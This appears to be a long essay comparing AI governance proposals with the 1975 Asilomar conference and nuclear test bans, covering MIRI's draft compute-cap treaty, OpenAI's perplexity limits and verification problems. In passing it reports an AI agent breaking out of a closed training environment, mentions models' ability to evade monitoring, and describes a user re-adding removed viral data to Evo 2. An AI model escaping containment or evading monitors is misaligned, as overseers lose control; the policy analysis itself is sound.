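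The critics also say that this approach backfired. Hurlbut argues that self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually breeds "reactive distrust". His main example, in the essay with Jasanoff and Saha, is the long fight over genetically modified crops, in which the public reopened the questions about ecology, ownership and food that Asilomar had left out. Shobita Parthasarathy, a science policy scholar at the University of Michigan, made a similar case in February 2025 at a conference session on who is in the room when people talk about AI. She said that scientists learned from Asilomar to treat technical knowledge as the main thing needed to settle a controversy, which left people feeling that they had little say in policies that affected them (Ford School of Public Policy, *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s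 legacy*, 2025). It is hard to tell how much of the distrust goes back to one meeting, since regulators and seed companies made many unpopular decisions in the following decades.

### Blue and Hogan on the Future of Life Institute

The Canadian academics Gwendolyn Blue (University of Calgary) and Mél Hogan (Queen's University) apply this criticism to AI in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024). They treat the institute's 2017 meeting, the AI principles it produced and the pause letter as one process that borrowed Asilomar's methods. The paper's title echoes Hurlbut's view that the Asilomar model "gets democracy wrong" because it lets the people who stand to profit from a technology shape it.

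Blue and Hogan first charge that the institute used the process to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a high moral priority. They argue that this drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from documented harms such as surveillance, discrimination and the concentration of corporate power. They contrast this with 1975, when the biologists kept to laboratory risks they understood. The charge fits parts of the pause letter, but it also included questions about propaganda and job losses, which are not distant concerns.

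The second charge is that the public had almost no part in the process. The institute published the talks and principles from 2017, but only invited people could shape them. Leading researchers on AI's social harms, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, neither attended the meeting nor signed the principles or the pause letter. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues publicly denounced the letter soon after it appeared. Blue and Hogan object in particular to its promise to give society "a chance to adapt", because it treats the public as having to adjust to AI with no role in directing it. The institute's account of how it ran its conferences and drafted the letter supports this charge.

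The third charge is that the process strengthened industry's control. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 conference, whereas Blue and Hogan say that wealthy people and technology institutions with a financial stake in AI coordinated the institute's version. They quote Berg's 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for his model to work. This charge fits the 2017 meeting better than the pause letter, which also called on governments to act. Blue and Hogan also say that a pause conflicts with the technology industry's pursuit of profit, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it strengthens the industry's control.

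They also point out that the biologists halted their experiments before meeting, whereas the participants who endorsed the institute's principles in 2017 had not paused any work.

Some participants in the 1975 conference had already reached a similar conclusion about commercial interests. In 2000, Capron organised a 25th-anniversary meeting, which many of the original organisers attended. Blue and Hogan report that the participants thought the original model was no longer suitable, partly because opinion on biotechnology had become polarised and partly because commercial forces in genomics created conflicts of interest.

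### The anniversary meeting of February 2025

For the conference's 50th anniversary in February 2025, Campos, the bioengineer Drew Endy and the Science History Institute brought about 300 people to Asilomar for a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". They invited social scientists, policymakers, artists, journalists and members of Indigenous communities as well as biologists. Sixty places went to younger participants, whom the organisers called next-generation leaders. Researchers came from China and the Global South, neither of which had been represented in 1975. The meeting had five themes: AI's use in biotechnology, biological weapons, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms and the future of the field.

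The organisers still chose who came. Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of genetically modified crops, called the meeting "a closed-door event with 300 selected participants". Kosmehl, a campaigner for the group Save Our Seeds and one of the younger participants, needed a grant to get there (Kosmehl 2025). Even *On Trust* (Kong 2025), one of the meeting's own documents, describes the participants as "our own collective bubble".

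With so many subjects, participants soon found they could not agree on a position for each theme, let alone one statement for the whole meeting. Instead, they drafted nearly thirty short documents and revised them over the next three months. The organisers published the 27 that at least 10 per cent of attendees, or about 30 people, endorsed. They called these documents entreaties, meaning earnest requests for consideration, so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail.

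The AI document, *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, covers AI tools for biology, not the training of general models. It warns that these tools could help people develop biological weapons, and that many proposed safeguards still need to be built or properly tested. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, one proposal is "data access levels" for AI models, inspired by the biosafety levels that grew out of the 1975 conference. The drafters said levels alone would not be enough. One working group had discussed Evo 2, a model whose developers had removed human-infecting viruses from its genetic training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had put the viral data back and posted the altered model online.

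The meeting addressed some subjects left out in 1975. One entreaty condemns biological weapons, and another proposes ways to assess the release of engineered organisms into the environment. But Cobb, who took part, reports in the Los Angeles Review of Books that participants did not debate human genetic engineering, gain-of-function research or gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. The organisers had explicitly raised gain-of-function research, and critics of gene drives attended. Few people directly criticised the biotechnology industry. Inviting a wider group evidently makes it easier to raise such subjects but does not ensure that anyone will raise them.

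In April 2026, a conference at Asilomar on AI in the nuclear and biological domains produced the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026). The meeting focused on weapons, which the biologists had left out in 1975. More than 100 experts discussed the principles, but the conference secretariat adopted them, so even fewer people made the final decision than in 1975.

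### What the narrow agenda bought

Defenders of the 1975 conference reply that it produced rules because it was narrow. Berg credited its success to a focused discussion of plausible risks that technical experts could address. The 2025 meeting gives this reply some support. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the scientists of 1975 publicly committed to working under containment, a commitment the NIH could turn into official guidelines. In their entreaties, the 2025 participants mostly asked other people to act, so they made no commitment that a regulator could adopt.

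Besides having a narrower agenda, the 1975 participants had a strong reason to agree on something within four days, because a moratorium was in force and many of them were impatient to get back to work, whereas in 2025 there was no moratorium to lift. The need for focus justifies leaving weapons and patents out of one meeting, but it doesn't explain why no other forum took them up at the time.

Another reply is that the press was there. Quartz reports that Berg put journalists at about 15 per cent of the participants, somewhat more than Cobb's count of 16 implies. Kennedy's phrase "in private" was therefore not literally true. But the journalists could only tell the public what the scientists had decided, and the critics object to who made the decisions.

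The best-supported reply is that public bodies soon took over. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on historical precedents for governing AI, calls the biologists' self-policing a small part of a much larger process. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines in June 1976, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA. The city then created a review board of scientists, physicians, officials and other citizens, which met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. Researchers from Harvard and MIT had to explain their plans to people outside the field, knowing that the city might ban the work completely if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that went beyond the federal requirements, with a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections.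 At least six other cities and towns developed their own rules.

This history is evidence against the claim that scientists kept all the power to decide. It is weaker evidence against the complaint that they set the agenda, because the NIH based its guidelines on the Asilomar recommendations, and the requirements Cambridge added still dealt with laboratory safety. Citizens gained a real say in how researchers should contain their experiments, but much less say in who would own the results or whether companies should release engineered organisms into fields.

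### A pause negotiated by AI companies

In November 2026 OpenAI began to propose terms for restraint across its industry. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested shared limits on AI development, measured by perplexity, roughly how badly a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

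The criticism of Asilomar is directly relevant to an agreement of this kind, because someone has to choose the measure that determines which systems count as dangerous and judge whether the safeguards are good enough for development to resume. If the companies do both, and define the danger as losing control of superintelligence, they could leave out surveillance, unemployment and their own market power, much as the biologists left out patents and crops. OpenAI does discuss commerce in its statement, but it says that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, and as a large competitor it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

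A commentary in Fortune (2024) argued that scientists should shape AI's guardrails, as they did at Asilomar, because governments and businesses most need restraining. But it is hard to separate scientists from businesses in AI, because most of the scientists work for them.

Cambridge's review board is a better model for outside involvement than inviting a wider range of people to a conference. The board could question the experts, and the threat of a ban gave them a reason to take its questions seriously. An equivalent for AI would need legal power over training runs, which an advisory panel appointed by the companies would lack. It would also need time, since the Cambridge board took months to deal with one set of laboratory techniques. A small group could therefore reasonably arrange a short halt on its own, as long as a public body then decided the terms for resuming.

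The biologists' halt began seven months before the conference, so objections to how the conference was run do not weaken the halt as proof that scientists sometimes hold back. That remains true even if the researchers stopped partly to keep legislators away, though the example may be less relevant to researchers who face no threat of outside control.

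## Nuclear test bans as a model for limits on AI training

The biologists' moratorium worked because the researchers were willing to stop. Governments would have to act to halt AI developers who want to continue, and the nuclear test bans are a more natural model for that. In this comparison, a large training run corresponds to a nuclear test. A bomb designer needs a test to find out whether a new design works, and an AI developer needs a large run to turn chips, data and plans into a more capable model. Each is an expensive physical event that the programme cannot easily do without, so a government that bans it slows the whole programme without having to control every earlier step.

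A nuclear test destroys the device and gives its designers information that they still have to turn into weapons, whereas a training run leaves a finished model. States can also build a bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, but a large model cannot exist until someone has trained it. A limit on training therefore reaches further than a test ban, because it also limits production, and it has to come earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a model capable of catastrophic harm exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

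### From Miotti's compute cap to the 2025 draft

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a complete treaty when few others had tried. States would prohibit AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) to develop. For systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards, such as outside audits and information security rules. A separate clause would prohibit human-level AI, however little computation it needed.

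Miotti took principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention and cited no test ban. The proposal resembles a test ban in setting a numerical limit on one step of development. But Miotti's limit also covered possession and use, whereas no test ban ever required a state to give up a weapon. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own later proposal, so Miotti's limit would have taken it out of service when it was already widely used.

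Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so a few holdouts could not block it as they have blocked the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The drawback is that any two countries could bring the AI treaty into force without the United States or China.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. In August 2025 one of its researchers presented a draft treaty in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025). Scher listed limits on nuclear testing among the historical analogies, which serve as existence proofs in the sense used earlier. Scher told the audience that they show people have done similar things before, not that doing so again will be easy.

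Scher also listed differences between AI and nuclear weapons, including one that favours a treaty. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would endanger its owner too. Governments that believed this would have a stronger reason to comply than the nuclear powers had. Scher conceded that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is not yet universally seen as dangerous.

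MIRI put an early version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and published the full report, with stricter rules, in November 2025. The web version required a developer to report a medium-sized training run to an international agency, and 30 days of silence from the agency counted as approval unless it asked for more time. The November version requires American and Chinese inspectors at the training site to both approve the run in writing before it starts. It also replaces a council of 15 states with one that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto.

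### Which test ban the annotations cite

Each article of the draft comes with notes on historical precedent. For Article IV, which limits training, Scher and colleagues use the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 to show that numerical caps are common in international agreements and prevent disputes over vaguer wording. They claim only that the treaty hindered the development of larger warheads "at least somewhat". They compare this with AI, where more capable, and so more hazardous, models have needed larger training runs. They also argue that a cap makes it less likely that someone will cross a dangerous threshold by accident, a benefit they admit has no nuclear parallel.

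The 1963 treaty appears under Article IV only in a footnote, which says that the two powers had already stopped other kinds of tests. The notes on Article V, which would gather AI chips into monitored facilities, cite the treaty as an example of first limiting what inspectors can find. The treaty exempted underground tests because they were hard to detect, and an AI agreement could likewise start with data centres of more than 100,000 chips and work down to smaller ones. The case for Article IV does not draw on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. MIRI borrows a numerical cap and a gradual approach from test-ban history, rather than a total ban.

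The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and the limit was due to start in March 1976. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to exchange data on the geology of their test sites, so that each could better estimate the size of the other's explosions. Because designers could not predict a yield exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Long before the treaty entered into force in December 1990, both said they would observe the limit, and negotiators later strengthened the verification rules before the treaty took effect. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test that October, so the treaty never legally applied to a Soviet test. It is therefore a better precedent for a political commitment to a numerical limit than for a binding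 cap.

| | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Compute cap treaty, 2023 | MIRI draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit counts | Explosive yield | Training computation | Training computation |
| Prohibited | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; post-training above 10²³ |
| Allowed under supervision | Smaller tests, with data exchange | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP |
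| Free of control | None | Below 10²¹ FLOP | Below 10²² FLOP |
| What already exists | Warheads stay | Systems above the limit go | Models stay in use |

A yield cap had a weakness that a training cap lacks, because weapons designers could test a large bomb at reduced power and calculate how it would perform at full power. In the late 1980s the United States began producing the W88, a submarine missile warhead with an estimated yield of 475 kilotons, more than three times the limit on tests. AI developers also use small training runs to predict how a large model will perform, but they still have to do the large run to get the model.

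### Where the draft's lines fall

MIRI would have preferred to limit AI models' abilities directly. According to its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, it chose to limit training computation instead because nobody can know what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late. A developer can accurately estimate the computation before a training run begins, so an AI agreement would have less need to allow for unintended breaches.

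A standard approximation shows how the bands work:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers divide text into word fragments called tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text, roughly the dimensions of the smallest Llama 3 model that Meta released in 2024, takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, the developer would have to report the run and obtain approval. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times the limit, so that run would be banned. The developer could still train the larger model legally by stopping at about 2.4 trillion tokens, but it would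 be weaker than if trained on the full text.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit so that hobbyists would not cross it by mistake.

Post-training means the later stages of training, and the draft extends the term to any further work on a model that predates the agreement. Between 50 and 100 such models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could not realistically stop people from using those models, so the limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to prevent large improvements to them.

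The ban thus starts below what leading developers had already done. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap ships, and the 1991 treaty that cut nuclear arsenals as evidence that states have accepted limits below the existing maximum. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 would have been a better example because, like the MIRI draft, it restricted only future activity and left existing stocks alone. Its cap was also less than a thirtieth of the size of an underground explosion of about five megatons that the United States had set off in 1971.

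Even a count of operations needs careful definition. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training with shorter, less precise numbers and might argue that those operations do not count. The MIRI draft addresses this by using the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Yield measures the energy a bomb releases, so 150 kilotons meant the same in 1990 as in 1974. A fixed limit on FLOP, the computation used to train a model, would allow more capable models over time, because developers keep finding better algorithms and data that achieve the same result with less computation. MIRI relies on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year.

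At that rate, a training run after *t* years achieves as much as a run 3ᵗ times as large would have at the start. After three years the factor is 27, so a legal run just under 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the original efficiency, which is above the 10²⁵ FLOP mark that GPT-4 was the first to pass. To hold ability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. After a little more than four years, the factor reaches 100, and a run small enough to need no approval would match one at the original 10²⁴ FLOP cap.

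The draft appeared in November 2025, so on this estimate its cap was already about two-thirds weaker by late 2026. The loss may be larger, because MIRI wrote that more recent data showed a "much faster" trend, though it gave no figure. If the rate were tenfold a year, the cap would weaken 1,000-fold in three years. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research group Epoch AI also found acceleration, with the best score on its index of AI abilities growing almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. But the index also rises when companies buy more chips, so the finding doesn't give a rate of efficiency gains.

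Miotti proposed a conference at least once a year to revise the limits. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change them immediately in an emergency, but keeping the change beyond 30 days would require the council's agreement. MIRI doesn't think revision is enough, because the cap would eventually fall to what ordinary home computers can do, so its draft would also ban research that makes training much more efficient. Nuclear test bans, by contrast, left physicists free to study bomb design on paper and in the laboratory. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but say that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. An advance like that would come with little warning.

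### Testing after 1963

The history of the Partial Test Ban Treaty is sceptics' best evidence against limits of this kind on AI training. After signing it, the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests than they had before, all underground, and designed warheads small enough for a single missile to carry several. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

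AI developers might likewise shift from the activity a treaty restricts to one it still allows. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest how much progress they could still make. The figures cover pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. Apart from one larger model, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. If that is right, a cap that froze pre-training at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have done little to slow OpenAI until late 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the pattern in the figures is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured them. Mowshowitz doubts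 this but notes that the company used only a small amount of test data.

Supporters of partial limits can answer that the 1963 treaty stopped its parties' tests in the atmosphere, and that radioactive fallout declined. Underground tests cost more to prepare, and very large explosions are hard to contain underground, so nobody has repeated the Soviet explosion of about 50 megatons in 1961. The MIRI draft also covers the routes shown in OpenAI's figures, since its definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning (training by reward) and it caps post-training separately.

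How far this answer succeeds depends on what the limit is for. The 1963 treaty succeeded as a measure against fallout but did much less to restrain the arms race, which was the aim most like MIRI's. Partial restraint also brought partial benefits, since one more nuclear test made the arsenals only slightly more dangerous. MIRI, by contrast, fears a threshold beyond which a single model could be fatal. Slowing the approach to that threshold would only postpone the disaster unless people used the delay to make AI safe or agree on a stricter limit. The nuclear powers took 33 years to move from the partial treaty to a comprehensive one. For gradual harms, such as job losses or wider misuse, a slower pace is useful even if nothing stricter follows.

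### Perplexity as an alternative to computation

AI companies took up the question of what to measure in late 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, would base OpenAI's proposed industry limits mainly on perplexity, measured after pre-training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averages over a long text and reverses the sign:

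log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln(probability of each actual token)

Researchers also call this number the loss, and lower is better. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, 0.99 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at around 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

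Under the proposal, developers would commit to "common limits" and cross the first only when they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out. The Berg letter had set a similar condition for ending its deferral. But when OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea a week after Pachocki's essay, they still did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen after a breach, as Constantin noted. They did disclose that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a closed training environment.

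Perplexity's one clear advantage over FLOP is that it measures a result, as kilotons do, so a limit on it does not weaken when developers learn to pre-train more efficiently. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who for this reason considers perplexity much better than computation alone.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but a flawed basis for a limit, for three reasons. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change it by rearranging training or reformatting the test. And a cap on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. The 1963 test ban, by contrast, pushed testing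 underground, which was at least cleaner than the tests it prohibited.

A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists figures from Kaplan's post that support the first drawback. The right-hand column is Anthropic's internal index of overall ability:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
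| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

Comparing companies is harder still. Each measures loss on its own private code, so Kaplan says that only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, an objection Davidmanheim (2026) raised in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* on the day of the proposal. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, and the second model appears far closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, provided that everyone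 used the same test text.

Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so a naive limit would restrict Anthropic first and the company has an interest in rejecting it. The evidence in the table comes from OpenAI's models, so this interest doesn't weaken it, although the index is Anthropic's own. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the proposal, had already written that perplexity misses "at least half the picture".

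Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear than FLOP or loss, but a developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, which is the problem that led MIRI to count operations. A limit based on these measures could require a company to stop after a dangerous run, but deciding whether to begin the run would still take a forecast, such as a FLOP count.

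## Whether a training run can be detected as a nuclear test can

The parties to any limit will each want to know whether the others are keeping to it. They can usually detect a nuclear test from outside the country, because an underground explosion sends waves through the Earth that instruments record thousands of kilometres away. A training run has no such signature. It uses electricity, gives off heat and moves data between chips, but so does a data centre that is answering customers' questions.

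Critics who raise this difference compare current AI with seismology after several decades of work. When the test-ban talks began in 1958, scientists could not agree on what their instruments would show, and that disagreement helped determine which tests the 1963 treaty covered.

### How outsiders detect a test

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, divides verification into three tasks. Detection means noticing that something has shaken the ground and locating it. Identification means establishing that it was a nuclear explosion rather than an earthquake or quarry blast. If a treaty caps the size of tests, analysts must also estimate the explosion's yield.

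Explosions and earthquakes leave different seismic records. An explosion gives the surrounding rock one short push. In an earthquake, rock slips for longer, along a surface much larger than the cavity a bomb makes. When the two produce equally strong P waves, the fast waves that pass through the Earth's interior, the explosion therefore produces weaker surface waves, which travel along the ground. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) illustrates this with a Nevada test and an earthquake at nearby Yucca Mountain. Their local magnitudes were similar, 5.6 and 5.7, but the earthquake's surface waves were about ten times as large.

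The monitoring network built for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has about 300 stations. Its four kinds of sensor detect seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles. Analysts estimate where the particles came from by running a model of the world's winds backwards. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), and its operators budgeted roughly $100 million for verification in 2020. Satellites monitor for the flash of an explosion in the open air. In 1979, before the network existed, an American Vela satellite recorded what looked like such a flash, and the evidence on whether it was a nuclear test is still mixed.

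Seismologists estimate yield from the magnitude of the P waves. The National Research Council gives a formula for each of the two main test sites, where *W* is the yield in kilotons:

East Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.77 × log₁₀ *W*

Nevada: magnitude = 3.87 + 0.86 × log₁₀ *W*

A one-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan registers a seismic magnitude of 4.45, and a 150-kiloton test, the largest the Threshold Test Ban Treaty allows, registers about 6.13. Both figures come from the formula 4.45 + 0.77 log₁₀ Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons.

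| Yield | East Kazakhstan | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.87 |
| 150 kilotons | 6.13 | 5.74 |

Each whole step in magnitude means waves ten times as large, so the bigger Kazakh test produces waves about 47 times as large as the smaller one's. Usually only stations in the same region record events below magnitude 4, so distant instruments might miss a one-kiloton test in Nevada but record one of the same size in Kazakhstan.

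The estimates are also rough. Even after corrections, magnitude readings of the same event typically scatter by at least 0.3 between stations. Under the Kazakh formula, an error of that size could make a 150-kiloton test look like anything from about 60 to 370 kilotons. Analysts therefore average readings from many stations, which is hardest for small tests because few stations record them.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that seismic networks can detect and identify explosions below one kiloton if nobody tries to muffle the signal, but that they will never be able to monitor explosions below some size with confidence. The accusation that China tested secretly in 2020 concerns events near that limit.

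### Two disputes over what the instruments showed

The negotiators of 1958 had very little data. Seismologists had derived their first formula linking magnitude to yield from some chemical explosions and a single underground nuclear test, Rainier, in Nevada. Later that year, data from another American test series, Hardtack II, suggested that the formula was wrong. If an explosion of a given size shook the ground less than the delegates had assumed, it would be harder to distinguish from a small earthquake, and inspectors would have to visit the sites of more doubtful events.

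Disagreement over verification was one reason the early talks on a complete ban failed. The United States wanted inspectors to visit some of the sites where a test was suspected, but the Soviet government suspected the inspectors would be spies. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, which they could not agree how to verify.

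The second dispute was about the size of tests. Tests of 150 kilotons were easy to detect and identify, but *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a 1988 conference paper, calls the estimation of yields "remarkably contentious". The formulas above show why. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, the most the treaty allowed, registered a magnitude of about 6.13. The Nevada formula would convert that magnitude to about 420 kilotons, nearly three times the limit, though this figure is only indicative because the formula was fitted to smaller tests. The rock beneath Nevada weakens P waves more than the rock beneath Kazakhstan does. American analysts corrected for this difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be.

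In March 1984 *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, called any such correction "at best an educated guess". It argued that Soviet tests in the same area all shared the same bias, so analysts could safely compare them with one another, and that the pattern strongly suggested violations. But although such comparisons show which tests were larger, analysts need at least one reliable yield to determine how large any of them was.

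*Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) concluded that analysts had falsely claimed Soviet cheating because they had not properly allowed for the geology. Another analysis of Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 estimated that the seven largest had nearly identical yields, close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a government testing up to a limit it meant to respect.

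Access to test sites eventually settled most of the argument. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. In 1997 the National Research Council reported that cooperation between Russian and American seismologists had established the yields at the major test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the 1988 experiment as a precedent for rivals working together on verification.

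Estimating the size of a training run from outside is likely to present the same difficulty. Measurements of electricity or heat can be used to estimate computation only after they have been calibrated against runs of known size on similar equipment. Without that calibration, a false accusation is as likely as a missed violation and can do an agreement as much harm.

### Anthropic's essay and Baker's argument

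*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, calls training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and says that their inputs have many other uses. It adds that even detectability, "a lower standard than verifiability", is much harder to achieve for AI than for other technologies. The essay still argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Anthropic expected to take part if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify.

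Favaro and Clark draw encouragement from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, not from a test ban. The treaty eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, and inspectors visited declared sites and permanently monitored a few assembly plants. It is a reasonable model for checking data centres, where the parties would also have to look inside. It also worked partly as a test ban because, as Baker points out, a country would have had to fly the forbidden missiles to keep or improve them, and others could track the flights.

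The missile treaty also shows that detection alone may achieve little. Twenty-six years after it took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing a forbidden missile, and later withdrew. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been adequate, but the treaty still collapsed because the violation continued after it was detected.

Favaro and Clark warn that such systems took decades to build, along with the trust behind them, and "We don't have that long."

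Baker had given a more hopeful answer in 2023, in research done mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. The paper covers three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest monitoring system in wide use had no known major failures, though weaker earlier systems did. The worst failure came in Iraq, where international inspectors checked declared nuclear sites while a secret weapons programme went on in buildings next door. Governments responded by giving the inspectors wider powers.

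For AI, Baker considers rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips. The chips would contain a mechanism for verification, such as a log of their activity that nobody could alter without leaving evidence, and inspectors would check that the mechanism was present and intact. Baker then goes through the main obstacles:

- **Secrecy.** Governments would have to disclose where data centres are. The United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of nuclear weapon bases.
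- **Cost.** Rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states already accept for nuclear materials.
- **Lack of precedent.** Nuclear inspectors started with research reactors and took on more sensitive facilities over decades.

With preparation, Baker concludes, each obstacle would shrink to a size that nuclear treaties have handled.

Much of Baker's argument depends on the words "with preparation". The preparations are secure and affordable methods of checking chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and a first, incomplete inspection system that governments can strengthen later. Sceptics doubt the chip-checking technology. The nuclear record is also weaker evidence than "no known major failure" suggests, because few states tried to cheat under the strongest systems and a successful secret violation would not be in the record. Still, rival governments have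 accepted foreign inspectors beside their missiles, which answers the claim that the secrecy and intrusion involved would be unprecedented.

Baker's closest model is the accounting of nuclear material, in which inspectors count something scarce and physical, and not the seismic network. Applied to AI, the three tasks of test-ban monitoring look like this:

| Task | Nuclear test | Training run |
|---|---|---|
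| Detection | Seismic waves, sound, particles, flashes | Large sites show in satellite images, chip sales and electricity use |
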